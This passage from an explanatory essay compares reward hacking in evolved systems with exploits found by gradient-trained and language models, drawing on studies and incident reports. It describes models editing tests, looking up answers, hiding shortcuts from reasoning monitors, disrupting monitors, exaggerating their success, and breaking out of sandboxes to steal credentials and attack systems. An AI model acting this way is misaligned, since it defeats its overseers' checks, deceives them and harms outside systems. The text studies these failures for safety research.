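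If an intended solution and a shortcut both fit the training data perfectly, training is more likely to produce the one that fills more of the parameter space. Similarly, among the robots that spun toward the light, one pattern of turning filled 70 percent of the possible settings. A network trained on alternating food and poison might learn the alternation instead of how to tell them apart, whether evolution or gradient descent set its weights.

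However, the experiments compared only functions with a perfect training score, so they do not show what happens when a rare exploit earns a higher reward than a common honest solution. Mingard and colleagues also mention that another group, which used a different method to approximate random finite-width networks, found larger differences between random and trained networks.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

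Two networks can give identical outputs and still work differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks from Picbreeder, a website where users breed pictures, with networks trained by gradient descent to draw the same pictures.

A Picbreeder network takes the position of one pixel and returns its colour, and running it on every pixel draws the whole picture. Each internal neuron also has a value at every pixel, so the researchers could display each neuron's values as a picture. Their main example was a network that draws a skull. They converted this evolved network into a standard layered form, made a copy with random weights, and trained the copy until its skull looked the same.

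In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted. Separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth, and changing a single weight could open the mouth or make the skull wink. The trained network produced a symmetrical picture only at its last layer, from a patchwork of unrelated patterns, and changing any weight distorted the skull in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network "fractured" because it represents one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and "entangled" because those pieces interfere with each other.

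The result held for two other pictures and for networks with a more common type of neuron. But the experiment changed the goal as well as the optimizer. People on Picbreeder chose pictures at each step, usually without a fixed target, while gradient descent was used to reproduce the finished skull. Kumar and colleagues think this difference in goals may be the cause. They expect evolution toward a single fixed objective to produce similar disorder, and suggest that gradient descent used to search for novelty might produce less of it. Evolving networks toward the finished skull as a fixed target would be a useful further test.

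They argue that language models may have the same problem, which would make it harder for the models to generalise and learn new things. Their evidence for this is much weaker than their evidence about the skull. It includes an observation that GPT-3's arithmetic depended on what kinds of objects it was adding up.

The two skull networks show that testing a network on every input cannot reveal how it will respond to further training. They produce the same output for every input, but small changes to their weights lead to very different pictures.

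### Evolution strategies in language models

The most direct comparison of exploits is in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* by Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026). They trained every parameter of language models as large as 14 billion parameters, using only 30 perturbed copies per step. Earlier work had used 10,000 or more copies for much smaller models.

In one experiment, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give shorter answers. The reward measured only brevity, so a short string of nonsense could earn as much as a short, correct answer. When trained with GRPO, a gradient-based method, the model sometimes produced such nonsense. Penalizing KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's outputs had moved from the original model's, prevented this if the penalty's strength, β, was high enough.

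| Method | Reward | KL divergence | Nonsense answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 | In some runs |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | In some runs |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | None seen |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | None seen |
| Evolution strategy, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 | 0.274 | None seen |
| Evolution strategy, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 | 0.813 | None seen |

The averages leave out the runs that produced nonsense. Each setting had four runs, so the table contains eight evolution strategy runs, none with an exploit. That result is still compatible with a true exploit rate of up to about 31 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The experiment also involved only one model and one exploit.

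Qiu and colleagues attribute the difference to smoothing. An evolution strategy rewards a whole neighbourhood of models, and they think a model that exploits the reward usually has worse neighbours. They add that reinforcement learning makes a random choice at every word, which gives it many chances to find a symbol that exploits the reward. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment tested neither. Their broader claim that evolution strategies are "inherently less susceptible" to reward hacking is too strong, given the Q*bert result.

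Other researchers have since tested how evolution strategies affect accuracy and forgetting, and their results show that comparisons with reinforcement learning depend heavily on the details. In Countdown, a puzzle in which players use arithmetic to reach a target number, Qiu and colleagues' evolution strategy beat every reinforcement learning method on all seven models. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used the same evolution strategy but a different implementation of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. GRPO won seven of the paper's eight comparisons, mostly by about four percentage points or less.

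The two studies' results differed most on Countdown with a Llama model of about a billion parameters. The evolution strategy's accuracy was similar in both, at 16.8 and 15.2 percent, but the best reinforcement learning result was 14.9 percent in Qiu and colleagues' study and 37.6 percent in Abdi and colleagues' study. The two groups may have measured accuracy somewhat differently, but most of this gap evidently comes from differences in their reinforcement learning. The amount of reward hacking could also depend on the implementation.

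Abdi and colleagues also found that the evolution strategy damaged abilities the model already had. As the strategy kept training a model on Countdown, the model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by about 10 percent from its best level, while it stayed stable under GRPO. They attributed the forgetting to how far the evolution strategy had moved the weights, which was about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had.

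### How far the weights move

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on four tasks in turn. The evolution strategy moved the weights about 90 to 110 times as far as GRPO did. Scores on a broad knowledge test fell by 3.7 percentage points under the evolution strategy and rose by 0.8 under GRPO. But scores on an instruction-following test rose by 2.2 points under the evolution strategy and fell by 1.3 under GRPO, so neither method was better at preserving both abilities.

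Most of the extra distance was random drift. Each step adds a little noise in directions that don't affect the task, and nothing corrects it. Hoy and colleagues show that the length of this drift should be about:

α√(dT/N)

d is the number of parameters, T the number of steps, and N the number of copies per step. With their settings of α = 0.00075 and N = 30, and 4 billion parameters, this gives 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400. They measured 87.28 and 173.00.

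The distance is therefore a poor measure of how different the solutions are. When Hoy and colleagues mixed the weights of the two trained models in various proportions, the mixtures performed about as well as the originals. Ba and colleagues found that a small share of larger weight changes produced all of the improvement on the task. They dispute that drift causes forgetting and think the earlier results came from overfitting to a small training set.

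Their own experiments show a difference in the answers, measured by Pass@1, the chance that a single answer is right, and Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K answers is right. A model that always solves 60 percent of the problems and never solves the rest scores 60 percent on both. A model with a 40 percent chance of solving each problem has a Pass@1 of 40 percent but a Pass@16 above 99.9 percent.

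On average, GRPO raised Pass@1 more than evolution strategies did, but raised Pass@16 and Pass@32 less. After training on school mathematics, GRPO's models did worse than the original models on both Pass@16 and Pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons. GRPO seems to narrow the variety of a model's answers more than evolution strategies do. A developer who samples many answers would therefore be more likely to see an unusual one, whether a clever solution or an exploit, from a model trained with an evolution strategy.

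Gradient training may change a model in more consistent directions than evolution does. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) trained a model that controls robots from images and instructions, varying the number of adjustable parameters between runs. The changes made by GRPO, a gradient-based method, had an average similarity of 0.41 across these runs, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The average was 0.17 for CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that adapts the shape of its perturbations.

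### Progress without better offspring

In most evolutionary algorithms, a population improves because some offspring are better than their parents. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) found that language models can improve even when every perturbed copy is worse than the original.

In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on small sudoku puzzles using 30 perturbed copies per step, with a perturbation scale of σ = 0.001 and a learning rate of α = 0.0005. At the start, some copies performed better than the model itself. Partway through training almost none did, yet the model kept improving. Smaller perturbations produced better copies, but the model learned much less from them.

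When a model has many parameters, all random perturbations of them have almost the same length, so they do about the same amount of general damage. Suppose this damage lowers each perturbed copy's score by ten points, but one copy also moves in a slightly helpful direction and gains 0.2 points, while another moves in a slightly harmful direction and loses another 0.2. Both copies score worse than the original, but the difference between their scores still shows which way to move.

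The averaged step does far less damage than a single perturbation because averaging cancels much of the noise. For this model, each perturbation has a length of about 84 (σ√d), while the noise in the averaged step has a length of about 7.6 (α√(d/N)). If damage grows with the square of the distance, as in Dailey and colleagues' simplified model, the step does about 120 times less damage. Moving toward the single best of the 30 copies also worked when the step was short enough, but averaging all of them worked better.

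This kind of evolution strategy tests a population but does not need any candidate to succeed. An ordinary evolutionary run can preserve a lucky exploit by copying the candidate that found it. Here, the strategy discards even a lucky candidate after it contributes one direction to the average, so its exploit survives only if the averaged step makes it more likely.

### The argument over transfer

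In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned about AI using two examples of evolved hardware, Thompson's tone discriminator and the accidental radio, which he described as meeting a formal criterion in ways the experimenters had not intended. He argued that a powerful search for anything that meets a criterion can find something its user would never have considered, and that this might be dangerous even if the software was meant only as a tool.

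This argument requires a criterion that captures only part of what the user wants, a search that can reach unusual solutions, and some solution that meets the criterion in a way the user doesn't want. Reinforcement learning can meet all three conditions, and none of them depends on mutation or reproduction. The hardware examples also required circuits that could use physical effects their designers had ignored. A model that only writes text has far fewer ways to use such effects than one that runs programs or controls a robot.

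The anecdote collection makes a more modest connection. Its organisers write that the stories show how hard it is to anticipate the behaviour an incentive will encourage. They suggest that people could practise with digital evolution to develop better intuitions before designing rewards for AI. The repeated failures to fix a score support this well.

AI researcher Quintin Pope objects to evolutionary analogies in his essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour does not. Some people support this prediction by pointing to humans, whose abilities grew very quickly compared with biological evolution.

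Pope replies that this growth had a cause that AI training lacks. Evolution shaped the brain's learning rules and basic drives, but people acquired most of their skills during their own lives. Nearly all of that learning was lost when they died, until culture allowed each generation to pass on much more. In AI training, updates go straight into the model's parameters and remain there, so there is no similar loss of learning to fix.

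Pope's objection concerns biological evolution and applies to few of the cases in the anecdote collection. Krcah's creatures didn't learn during their lives, and their genotypes determined how they moved. The food and poison experiment did have two levels, because evolution shaped networks that could then learn. But those networks exploited the alternating order of the items, which a model with only one level of training could also do. Pope's argument weakens predictions of a sudden jump in abilities that are based on human history, but it does not show that a faulty reward is safe to optimise.

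A more relevant objection is that evolution and gradient training share only some features. The entries below are based on how the methods work, not on measured rates.

| Feature of the evolved systems | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| A score that a candidate can earn without doing the task | Less room, because the model has to match supplied outputs | Yes, because the reward can be any score |
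| Errors in a simulator or test software | Usually out of reach | Yes, if they affect the reward |
| A regularity in the training material | Yes | Yes |
| A physical or software channel that the designers overlooked | Usually out of reach | Yes, if the model's actions can reach it |
| Solutions that fill much of the search space | Yes, as Mingard and colleagues found | Probably, but the starting model also matters |
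| Selection for surviving mutation | No | No, although evolution strategies favour robust parameters |
| Competing organisms | Rarely | Yes, if models train against each other |

The starting point also differs. Sims and Krcah began with random creatures, whereas developers usually apply reinforcement learning to a language model already trained on a huge amount of human writing. Most of the model's early answers resemble the human answers people had in mind when they designed the tests, so it should propose fewer solutions like the chaotic rock layers, at least at first.

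Qiu and colleagues' experiment gives some support to this idea. GRPO produced nonsense when the penalty for moving away from the original model was absent or weak, but they saw none when the penalty was stronger. But a model that stays close to human writing can still find the exploits that people would find, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers.

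## Unintended strategies in gradient-trained models

Language models that write code now often exploit the tests that check it. Gradient-trained agents produced simpler exploits years earlier, when they mostly played games and controlled simulated bodies. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes three that DeepMind researchers collected. One agent steered a boat in circles to pick up bonuses instead of finishing the race. Another was supposed to grab a ball with a claw, but fooled the human judge by hovering the claw in front of the ball. A third used a simulator error to slide along the ground instead of walking.

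In 2019, OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents also exploited simulator errors. The hiders pushed ramps out of the arena by using errors in how the simulator handled contact between objects. All of these agents found strategies similar to those of the evolved creatures.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of varying capability on rewards that were deliberately slightly wrong. In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway, and the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks merged, but larger ones stopped the car because merging slowed the more numerous cars already on the motorway. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time, which the researchers wanted to reduce. Some of these shifts in behaviour happened abruptly as capability increased, so a developer who had tested only a smaller network would have had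 no warning.

Comparisons of language models have not settled whether more capable ones exploit their tests more often. According to Rogero, two comparisons found that they generally do, though each found an exception in a different developer's models, and a third comparison found the opposite. More capable models do use more sophisticated exploits.

### Weak tests, stored answers and overlooked channels

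Incomplete tests cause similar trouble with language models as they did with GenProg. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave models programming problems in an environment where they could pass or bypass the tests without solving the problem. The researchers looked for exploits using held-back tests, language models as judges, a check for edited test files, and human review. They found that the best automatic method depends on whether the aim is to correct the scores or to find every exploit. For instance, a held-back test won't flag a model that edits the test file but also solves the problem.

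Models can also look up the answer. SWE-bench Pro is a benchmark of software problems, and some of the fixes are available online or in a project's version history. In June 2026, Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, had an AI agent audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max. The agent judged that in 63 percent of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the fix rather than worked it out. When Cursor sealed the version history and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 percent.

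These figures suggest that Opus could have solved many of the tasks whose fixes it looked up. If it retrieved 63 percent of its successful fixes, it retrieved fixes for about 55 percent of the tasks and worked them out for only about 32 percent. With the restrictions, it solved 73 percent, 41 points more than it had worked out before. If the two sets of runs are comparable, it could solve roughly three quarters of the tasks whose fixes it had retrieved. GenProg usually couldn't construct the right repair, so it had almost no successful repairs under better tests. A language model may exploit a test because that is easier, even when it could solve the task.

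Regularities in the training material also mislead trained models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions an agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Supervised training can have the same problem. Rogero describes a model meant to recognise pneumonia in chest scans that instead learned to recognise scans from hospitals with more pneumonia, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Both cases resemble the evolved networks that ate every other item.

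Sometimes the score rewards something nobody intended. OpenAI built a reward model, which scores answers, to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality. It gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the models trained with it learned to mention them. OpenAI then used some of those answers to train new models, which learned to do the same. A trait passed from one generation of models to the next, even though gradient training has no reproduction.

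OpenAI also overlooked a channel. Rogero reports that its models used an internal software management system for more than two months, first to pass messages to each other and later with administrator control. OpenAI patched the flaws in July 2026 and continued training, but within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents that later attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, were mainly trying to find out how the program that scored them worked. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, and they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

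### Loopholes in laws and contracts

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning would lead a model to find gaps in laws and contracts. They built 72 simulated environments. The 32 historical ones reconstruct real rules as they stood before certain known loopholes were closed. Another 20 contain loopholes that the researchers planted, and the last 20 move those loopholes into invented worlds, such as a magical academy.

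Training in each environment went through ten rounds:

1. The model reads the rules, its role, and how it can earn points. Nobody tells it to look for loopholes.
2. It writes six plans.
3. A second language model matches each plan to a list of possible actions, which the first model can't see, and works out the consequences and the points.
4. A plan that breaks a rule added in an earlier round earns no reward. Other plans earn more if they rank high among the six or beat the best previous score.
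5. A variant of GRPO updates the model's parameters. Each successful loophole becomes a new rule, called a patch, that the model has to follow in the next round.

In one environment, a traveller earns a point for every dollar saved on a flight and 50 points for arriving. The trained model recommended hidden-city tickets, where the traveller books a flight to a more distant city and gets off at a stop along the way. It also advised carrying only hand luggage and not linking frequent flyer accounts to these bookings. This single plan used loopholes that nine of the ten known patches cover.

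Whether this is an exploit depends on whose intention counts. The plan would get the traveller the cheap flight they wanted, but it would defeat the purpose of the airline's rules.

The comparison methods also produced 60 plans per environment but left the model's parameters unchanged. One of them, EvoPrompt, is an evolutionary algorithm in which a language model performs crossover and mutation. The table shows the percentage of known patches for which each method found the loophole.

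| Method | Historical rules | Planted loopholes | Invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling 60 plans from the original model | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 |
| Prompting repeatedly with the growing list of patches | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| EvoPrompt | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 |

In the table, only the results for the historical rules support Liu and colleagues' argument that search without parameter updates can't match training. EvoPrompt did slightly better than reinforcement learning on the planted loopholes and clearly better in the invented worlds, where simple sampling did best.

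Even on the historical rules, the original model could already find most of the loopholes. The percentages suggest ten known patches per environment, or 320 in total. If so, reinforcement learning found 196 loopholes, simple sampling 172 and EvoPrompt 171. Reinforcement learning was also more precise: 91 percent of its plans matched a known loophole, compared with 79 percent for EvoPrompt. A language model that judged the plans rated EvoPrompt's as more harmful but less feasible, which Liu and colleagues attribute to invented details about institutions.

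Patches worked only partly, as they had for Krcah and the physicists. When Liu and colleagues extended training to 100 rounds in five of the historical environments, most of the best scores came early, but the model kept finding loopholes, including 65 in the airline environment. Later plans often reworded an old exploit to fit the patches. In the last round, however, no plan passed in four of the five environments. The accumulated rules, as many as 58 in one environment, had evidently become hard to satisfy and may also have ruled out legitimate plans.

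The researchers also tried a penalty on KL divergence in three environments. Such a penalty had prevented nonsense answers in the comparison by Qiu and colleagues, but here it made little difference, probably because a sensible plan with a loophole is close to what the original model would write. The model found 67 to 73 percent of the known loopholes with the penalty and 70 percent without it. Making sampling less random helped most, but the model still found 57 percent.

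Refusals offered little protection, because the model often refused when asked directly to find a loophole but almost never refused when given the same rules and a way to earn points. When asked to check its own loopholes, it identified only 37 percent of them as exploitable.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a developer can sometimes read about an exploit before it happens, whereas Krcah had to watch his creatures fall over to discover theirs.

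Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable warning that it is taking shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Counting only the openly discussed shortcuts would have overestimated how well the penalty worked.

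For example, suppose a shortcut always earns 1 point, honest work earns 0.6 points on average, and mentioning a shortcut subtracts 1 point.

| What the model does | Reward without the penalty | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 1 | 0 |
| Takes a shortcut without mentioning it | 1 | 1 |
| Works honestly | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Before the penalty is added, training reinforces shortcuts equally whether or not the model mentions them. Afterwards, it reinforces unmentioned shortcuts more than mentioned ones, and even more than honest work. This can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone, because the penalty makes answers that mention a shortcut less likely than answers that use one without mentioning it.

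Ofria's organisms similarly evolved to pass his test by slowing their replication only while he tested them. In both cases, penalizing the behavior that the researcher could see left more behavior that went undetected.

The two cases differ in what changed and in the remedy. The organisms had to respond to some difference between the test and the main population. Google's figures concern what the model wrote about its shortcuts, and they don't show that it could tell a test from ordinary use. Ofria needed a better way to measure replication, whereas Google can leave the model's reasoning out of the penalty, and it gives this incident as an example of why it does so.

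Reasoning can also stop matching the answer without any penalty on the reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports models that tried to solve the problem properly in their reasoning and then submitted an exploit. This happened more often when the researchers used a stronger KL penalty. Unmentioned shortcuts alone are therefore not evidence that somebody penalised the reasoning, and Google's figure from before the penalty is essential for interpreting the later one.

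### Knowing how grading works

Unlike an evolving creature, which begins a run with no information about its score, a language model has usually been trained on text about software tests, exam cheating and reward hacking before reinforcement learning starts. This can affect which exploits it tries.

Researchers at Anthropic tested whether training models on synthetic documents about reward hacking would change how often the models exploited their rewards. It did, and most of the change came within the first 64 training steps, after about 59 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers acknowledge that real training data would rarely contain so much text on this subject.

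Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute studied how prior knowledge affects later reinforcement learning. They used programming tasks that a model could pass with any of three exploits. In one version, the instructions described the exploits but told the model not to use them. In another, the instructions did not mention the exploits, but the model had already trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described them.

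When the instructions described the exploits, all four models learned to use them for most settings of the KL penalty. With the documents alone, both Olmo models learned to use the exploits, but neither of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models did.

Describing an exploit to a model, even while prohibiting it, can help the model learn it, because the description makes the model more likely to try the exploit and so gives GRPO something to reinforce. If a description raises the rate of the exploit from one answer in 10,000 to one in ten, the share of eight-answer groups that include it rises from about 0.08 percent to 57 percent.

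Telling a model not to cheat may have little effect. Rogero reproduces the results of an experiment by METR, published in June 2025, in which the same task came with different instructions:

| Added instruction | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods that the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |

Every figure is a multiple of 5 percent, so there may have been as few as 20 runs per instruction. The differences between the rows could easily be due to chance, but the rate was high in all of them.

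Models also reason explicitly about how to pass checks. In OpenAI's training, one model wrote that it could "circumvent verify to always return true", which would make the checking function accept anything. Kunvar Thaman, who built a benchmark for reward hacking, found that the model's written reasoning gave an explicit rationale in 72 percent of reward hacking cases.

A language model can reason through a long exploit in a single attempt, combining several steps before it receives any reward. In Avida, by contrast, no population evolved EQU unless simpler functions also earned energy. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, found the encrypted answers online and tried to decode them. It succeeded in two runs and failed in 16. Training could reward a complete exploit without ever having rewarded its parts. Checking for rewarded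 intermediate steps makes sense for an evolutionary run, but it would miss such an exploit.

An explicit rationale doesn't prove that a model generally favours high scores over its instructions. Højmark and colleagues tested this more directly by training OpenAI's model o3 to hold certain beliefs about what users and developers wanted and what the grader would reward, then observing what it did when these conflicted. According to Rogero's summary, o3 strongly favoured what the grader would reward, and did so more as training progressed. A falling pole also gets a high score, but researchers can't give it a false belief about the score to see whether its behaviour changes.

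### Exploits that spread to other behaviour

A language model uses the same parameters for many tasks, so learning an exploit in one task can change its behaviour in others. By contrast, Krcah evolved his falling poles and his swimmers separately, so the poles would not have made the swimmers more likely to evolve an exploit.

Anthropic reported such a change in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Anthropic's researchers taught a model about exploits through synthetic documents or instructions, then trained it on programming tasks where the exploits worked. Rogero summarises the result as a drastic increase in other unwanted behaviour, including deception, disrupting monitoring, and sabotaging safety research.

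Golechha and colleagues repeated the experiment with openly available models, whose training other researchers can inspect. They used six tests of unwanted behaviour unrelated to the programming tasks. The table shows the percentage of misaligned responses for some of the models that learned the exploits.

| Model and source of knowledge | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
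|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, instructions | 4.0 | 18 | 1 |
| Olmo 32B, instructions | 6.4 | 27 | 7 |
| Olmo 7B, documents, first run | 12.8 | 65 | 4 |
| Olmo 7B, documents, second run | 10.0 | 39 | 10 |
| Olmo 32B, documents, first run | 6.3 | 25 | 9 |
| Olmo 32B, documents, second run | 5.7 | 15 | 15 |

One test, framing a colleague, accounts for most of the effect. It contributed 10.8 of the 12.8 points in the run with the highest average in the table. The rate on this test also varied a lot between two runs of the same model.

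Something other than reward hacking could also have caused the unwanted behaviour. Golechha and colleagues trained comparison models on the same tasks with the exploits disabled. After training on the documents, Olmo 32B behaved significantly worse than its comparison model. The result for Olmo 7B was less clear, because its comparison model had also become slightly more misaligned. In two of the four models, training on the documents increased unwanted behaviour before reinforcement learning began, which had not happened in Anthropic's experiment. Golechha and colleagues conclude that reward hacking occurred consistently but did not consistently spread to other behaviour.

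A larger experiment followed in August 2026. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Richard Qi, Benjamin Wright and colleagues trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of Anthropic's training environments that they knew to be exploitable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The checkpoint from before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

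A comparison with the earlier checkpoint can't separate the effect of reward hacking from that of so much additional reinforcement learning. Golechha and colleagues' comparison models address this problem better, although their models were much smaller and the behaviour was different.

The Opus-sized model seemed to behave well when no grader was apparent. Its developers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research, so its misbehavior spread less widely than in Anthropic's 2025 study. It had evidently learned from the exploits to go to extremes for a high score, but not to cause harm in general.

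Exploits also appear outside tests. Rogero reports that the research organisation Transluce analysed real coding sessions, looking for models that exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. It found high rates of both, with severe cases in nearly 2 percent of the sessions. The analysis doesn't show whether training on exploitable tasks caused this behaviour.

Anthropic's 2025 study tested several remedies. Training on human feedback removed the unwanted behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. Inoculation prompting worked better. In this method, the training instructions permit reward hacking, so a model that uses an exploit is following instructions. Training then reinforces the exploit without also reinforcing disobedience.

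Inoculation prompting has no equivalent in evolutionary computation, because a creature that falls over to earn a high score doesn't receive instructions. To stop the exploit, researchers have to change the score or the environment. Inoculation prompting leaves the exploit in place and is meant to limit what else the model learns from it. Rogero notes that researchers don't have a good understanding of why it works and have found gaps in it. Its developers recommend combining it with other safeguards.

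A model that misbehaves only when a score is at stake is hard to catch with ordinary tests. After real incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations in 2026, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not revealed such severe misalignment. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that a model can solve only by going outside the permitted systems.

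## Evolutionary search with language models proposing the changes

When a language model learns an exploit during training, the same process proposes the exploit and reinforces it. Some recent systems separate these two steps. A language model proposes changes to a program, and an evolutionary algorithm selects which programs survive. The Core War experiments worked this way, as does Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, the best-known system of this kind.

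### How the loop works

Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, describe what an AlphaEvolve user supplies: a description of the problem, a simple starting program, and an evaluator that AlphaEvolve cannot modify. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It selects some of the better-scoring programs found so far.
2. It puts their code into a prompt, along with the problem description and any advice from the user, and a language model writes a changed version.
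3. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
4. The new program joins the population, where a high score makes it more likely to become a parent.

The language model's parameters don't change during the search, so the population of programs holds all the progress made. OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, stores its programs in a MAP-Elites map and divides them among several "islands" that occasionally exchange their best programs.

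Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on several. The team usually evolved programs that search for an answer instead of constructing one directly. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. One slow call to the language model could therefore lead to millions of quick attempts.

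These systems help test which lessons carry over from evolution to trained models, because they change only the source of variation. Selection works much as it did for Sims and Krcah, but a model trained by gradient descent on human writing proposes the changes. Classical exploits should now be rare if they arose mainly because random mutation produces programs that no person would write, but they should persist if they arose mainly because selection favours whatever scores well. Their persistence wouldn't be conclusive evidence that selection is responsible, since a language model may also have learned to exploit tests during its own training.

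### Loopholes in AlphaEvolve's scores

Bäuerle and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. Exploits were a frequent problem. One user reported that a program had created a new type of list and "updated the meaning of length".

These programs are written in Python, which allows this. Suppose an evaluator checks every point in a list and then uses the list's length as the score. A program could score 1,000 by returning ten valid points in a custom list whose length method returns 1,000. The evaluator's code would be unchanged, but the program's own code would supply the length. One remedy would be to make the program write its answer as plain numbers and have the evaluator count them.

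Georgiev and colleagues also saw the search exploit loopholes, which they call a "cheating phenomenon". Some loopholes came from unreliable answers from cheap language models, and others from checking a condition only at selected points when it had to hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. The function −sin²(10πx) passes because it is zero at all 11 points, though it is negative everywhere between them. Halving the spacing would catch this function but not −sin²(20πx).

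A stricter test can close this gap. If the function can't change by more than L per unit of x, and the tested points are h apart, the evaluator can require a value of at least Lh/2 at each point. Every x is within h/2 of a tested point, so the function can't fall below zero anywhere.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. To test the probes, the researchers needed jailbreaks, which are requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards, so they also used AlphaEvolve to improve the instructions for writing them.

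In early runs, AlphaEvolve sometimes produced extremely long jailbreaks that crashed the servers. The crashes scored as successful jailbreaks because a missing response counted as a success. Counting a missing response as a failure reduced the problem.

The probe search had a different weakness. A probe's measured error depends partly on the random numbers it starts from, and AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs. Even if all the designs were equally good, chance would make the best one look about 3.5 standard deviations better than average. Training each design from four random starts and averaging the results would halve this false gain. Kramár and colleagues used several starts per design, and they also recommend tracking measures that the search does not optimise. They found that the evolved probes' gains were smaller on the final test than during the search.

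### A schedule with three transactions

In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) compared three evolutionary systems, running each 40 times on each of five tasks. One task was to schedule database transactions so that they finish quickly. Each program had to schedule three sets of 100 transactions, and its score was 1,000,000 / (1 + total time).

| System that found the program | Transactions scheduled | Total time | Score |
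|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 300 of 300 | 227 | 4,386 |
| OpenEvolve | About 255 of 300 | About 200 | 4,973 |
| AdaEvolve | 3 of 300 | 46 | 21,277 |

The evaluator checked that the transactions in a schedule were in a valid sequence, but not that the schedule included all of them. AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one transaction from each set and dropped the other 99.

Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs did this. A researcher who picked one run at random would have a 5 percent chance of seeing the exploit, and one who picked three would have about a 15 percent chance. A researcher who reported the best of all 40 would be certain to report it. Running a search more times is normally good practice, but it also makes the best result more likely to come from exploiting a faulty evaluator.

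In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) audited the programs from all five tasks. In the worst scheduling run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, and so did more than a third of all candidates. Once the exploit appeared in one program, selection kept supplying the language model with parents that contained it.

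The Cloudcast task, which is to plan cheap data transfers between cloud regions, had a subtler fault. The evaluator calculated the cost from prices listed in the plan itself, so a plan that listed prices too low would look cheaper than it was. Running the program again gave the same wrong cost. The researchers found the exploit only by comparing the plan with the network data they had supplied.

### Policies that kept the whole cache

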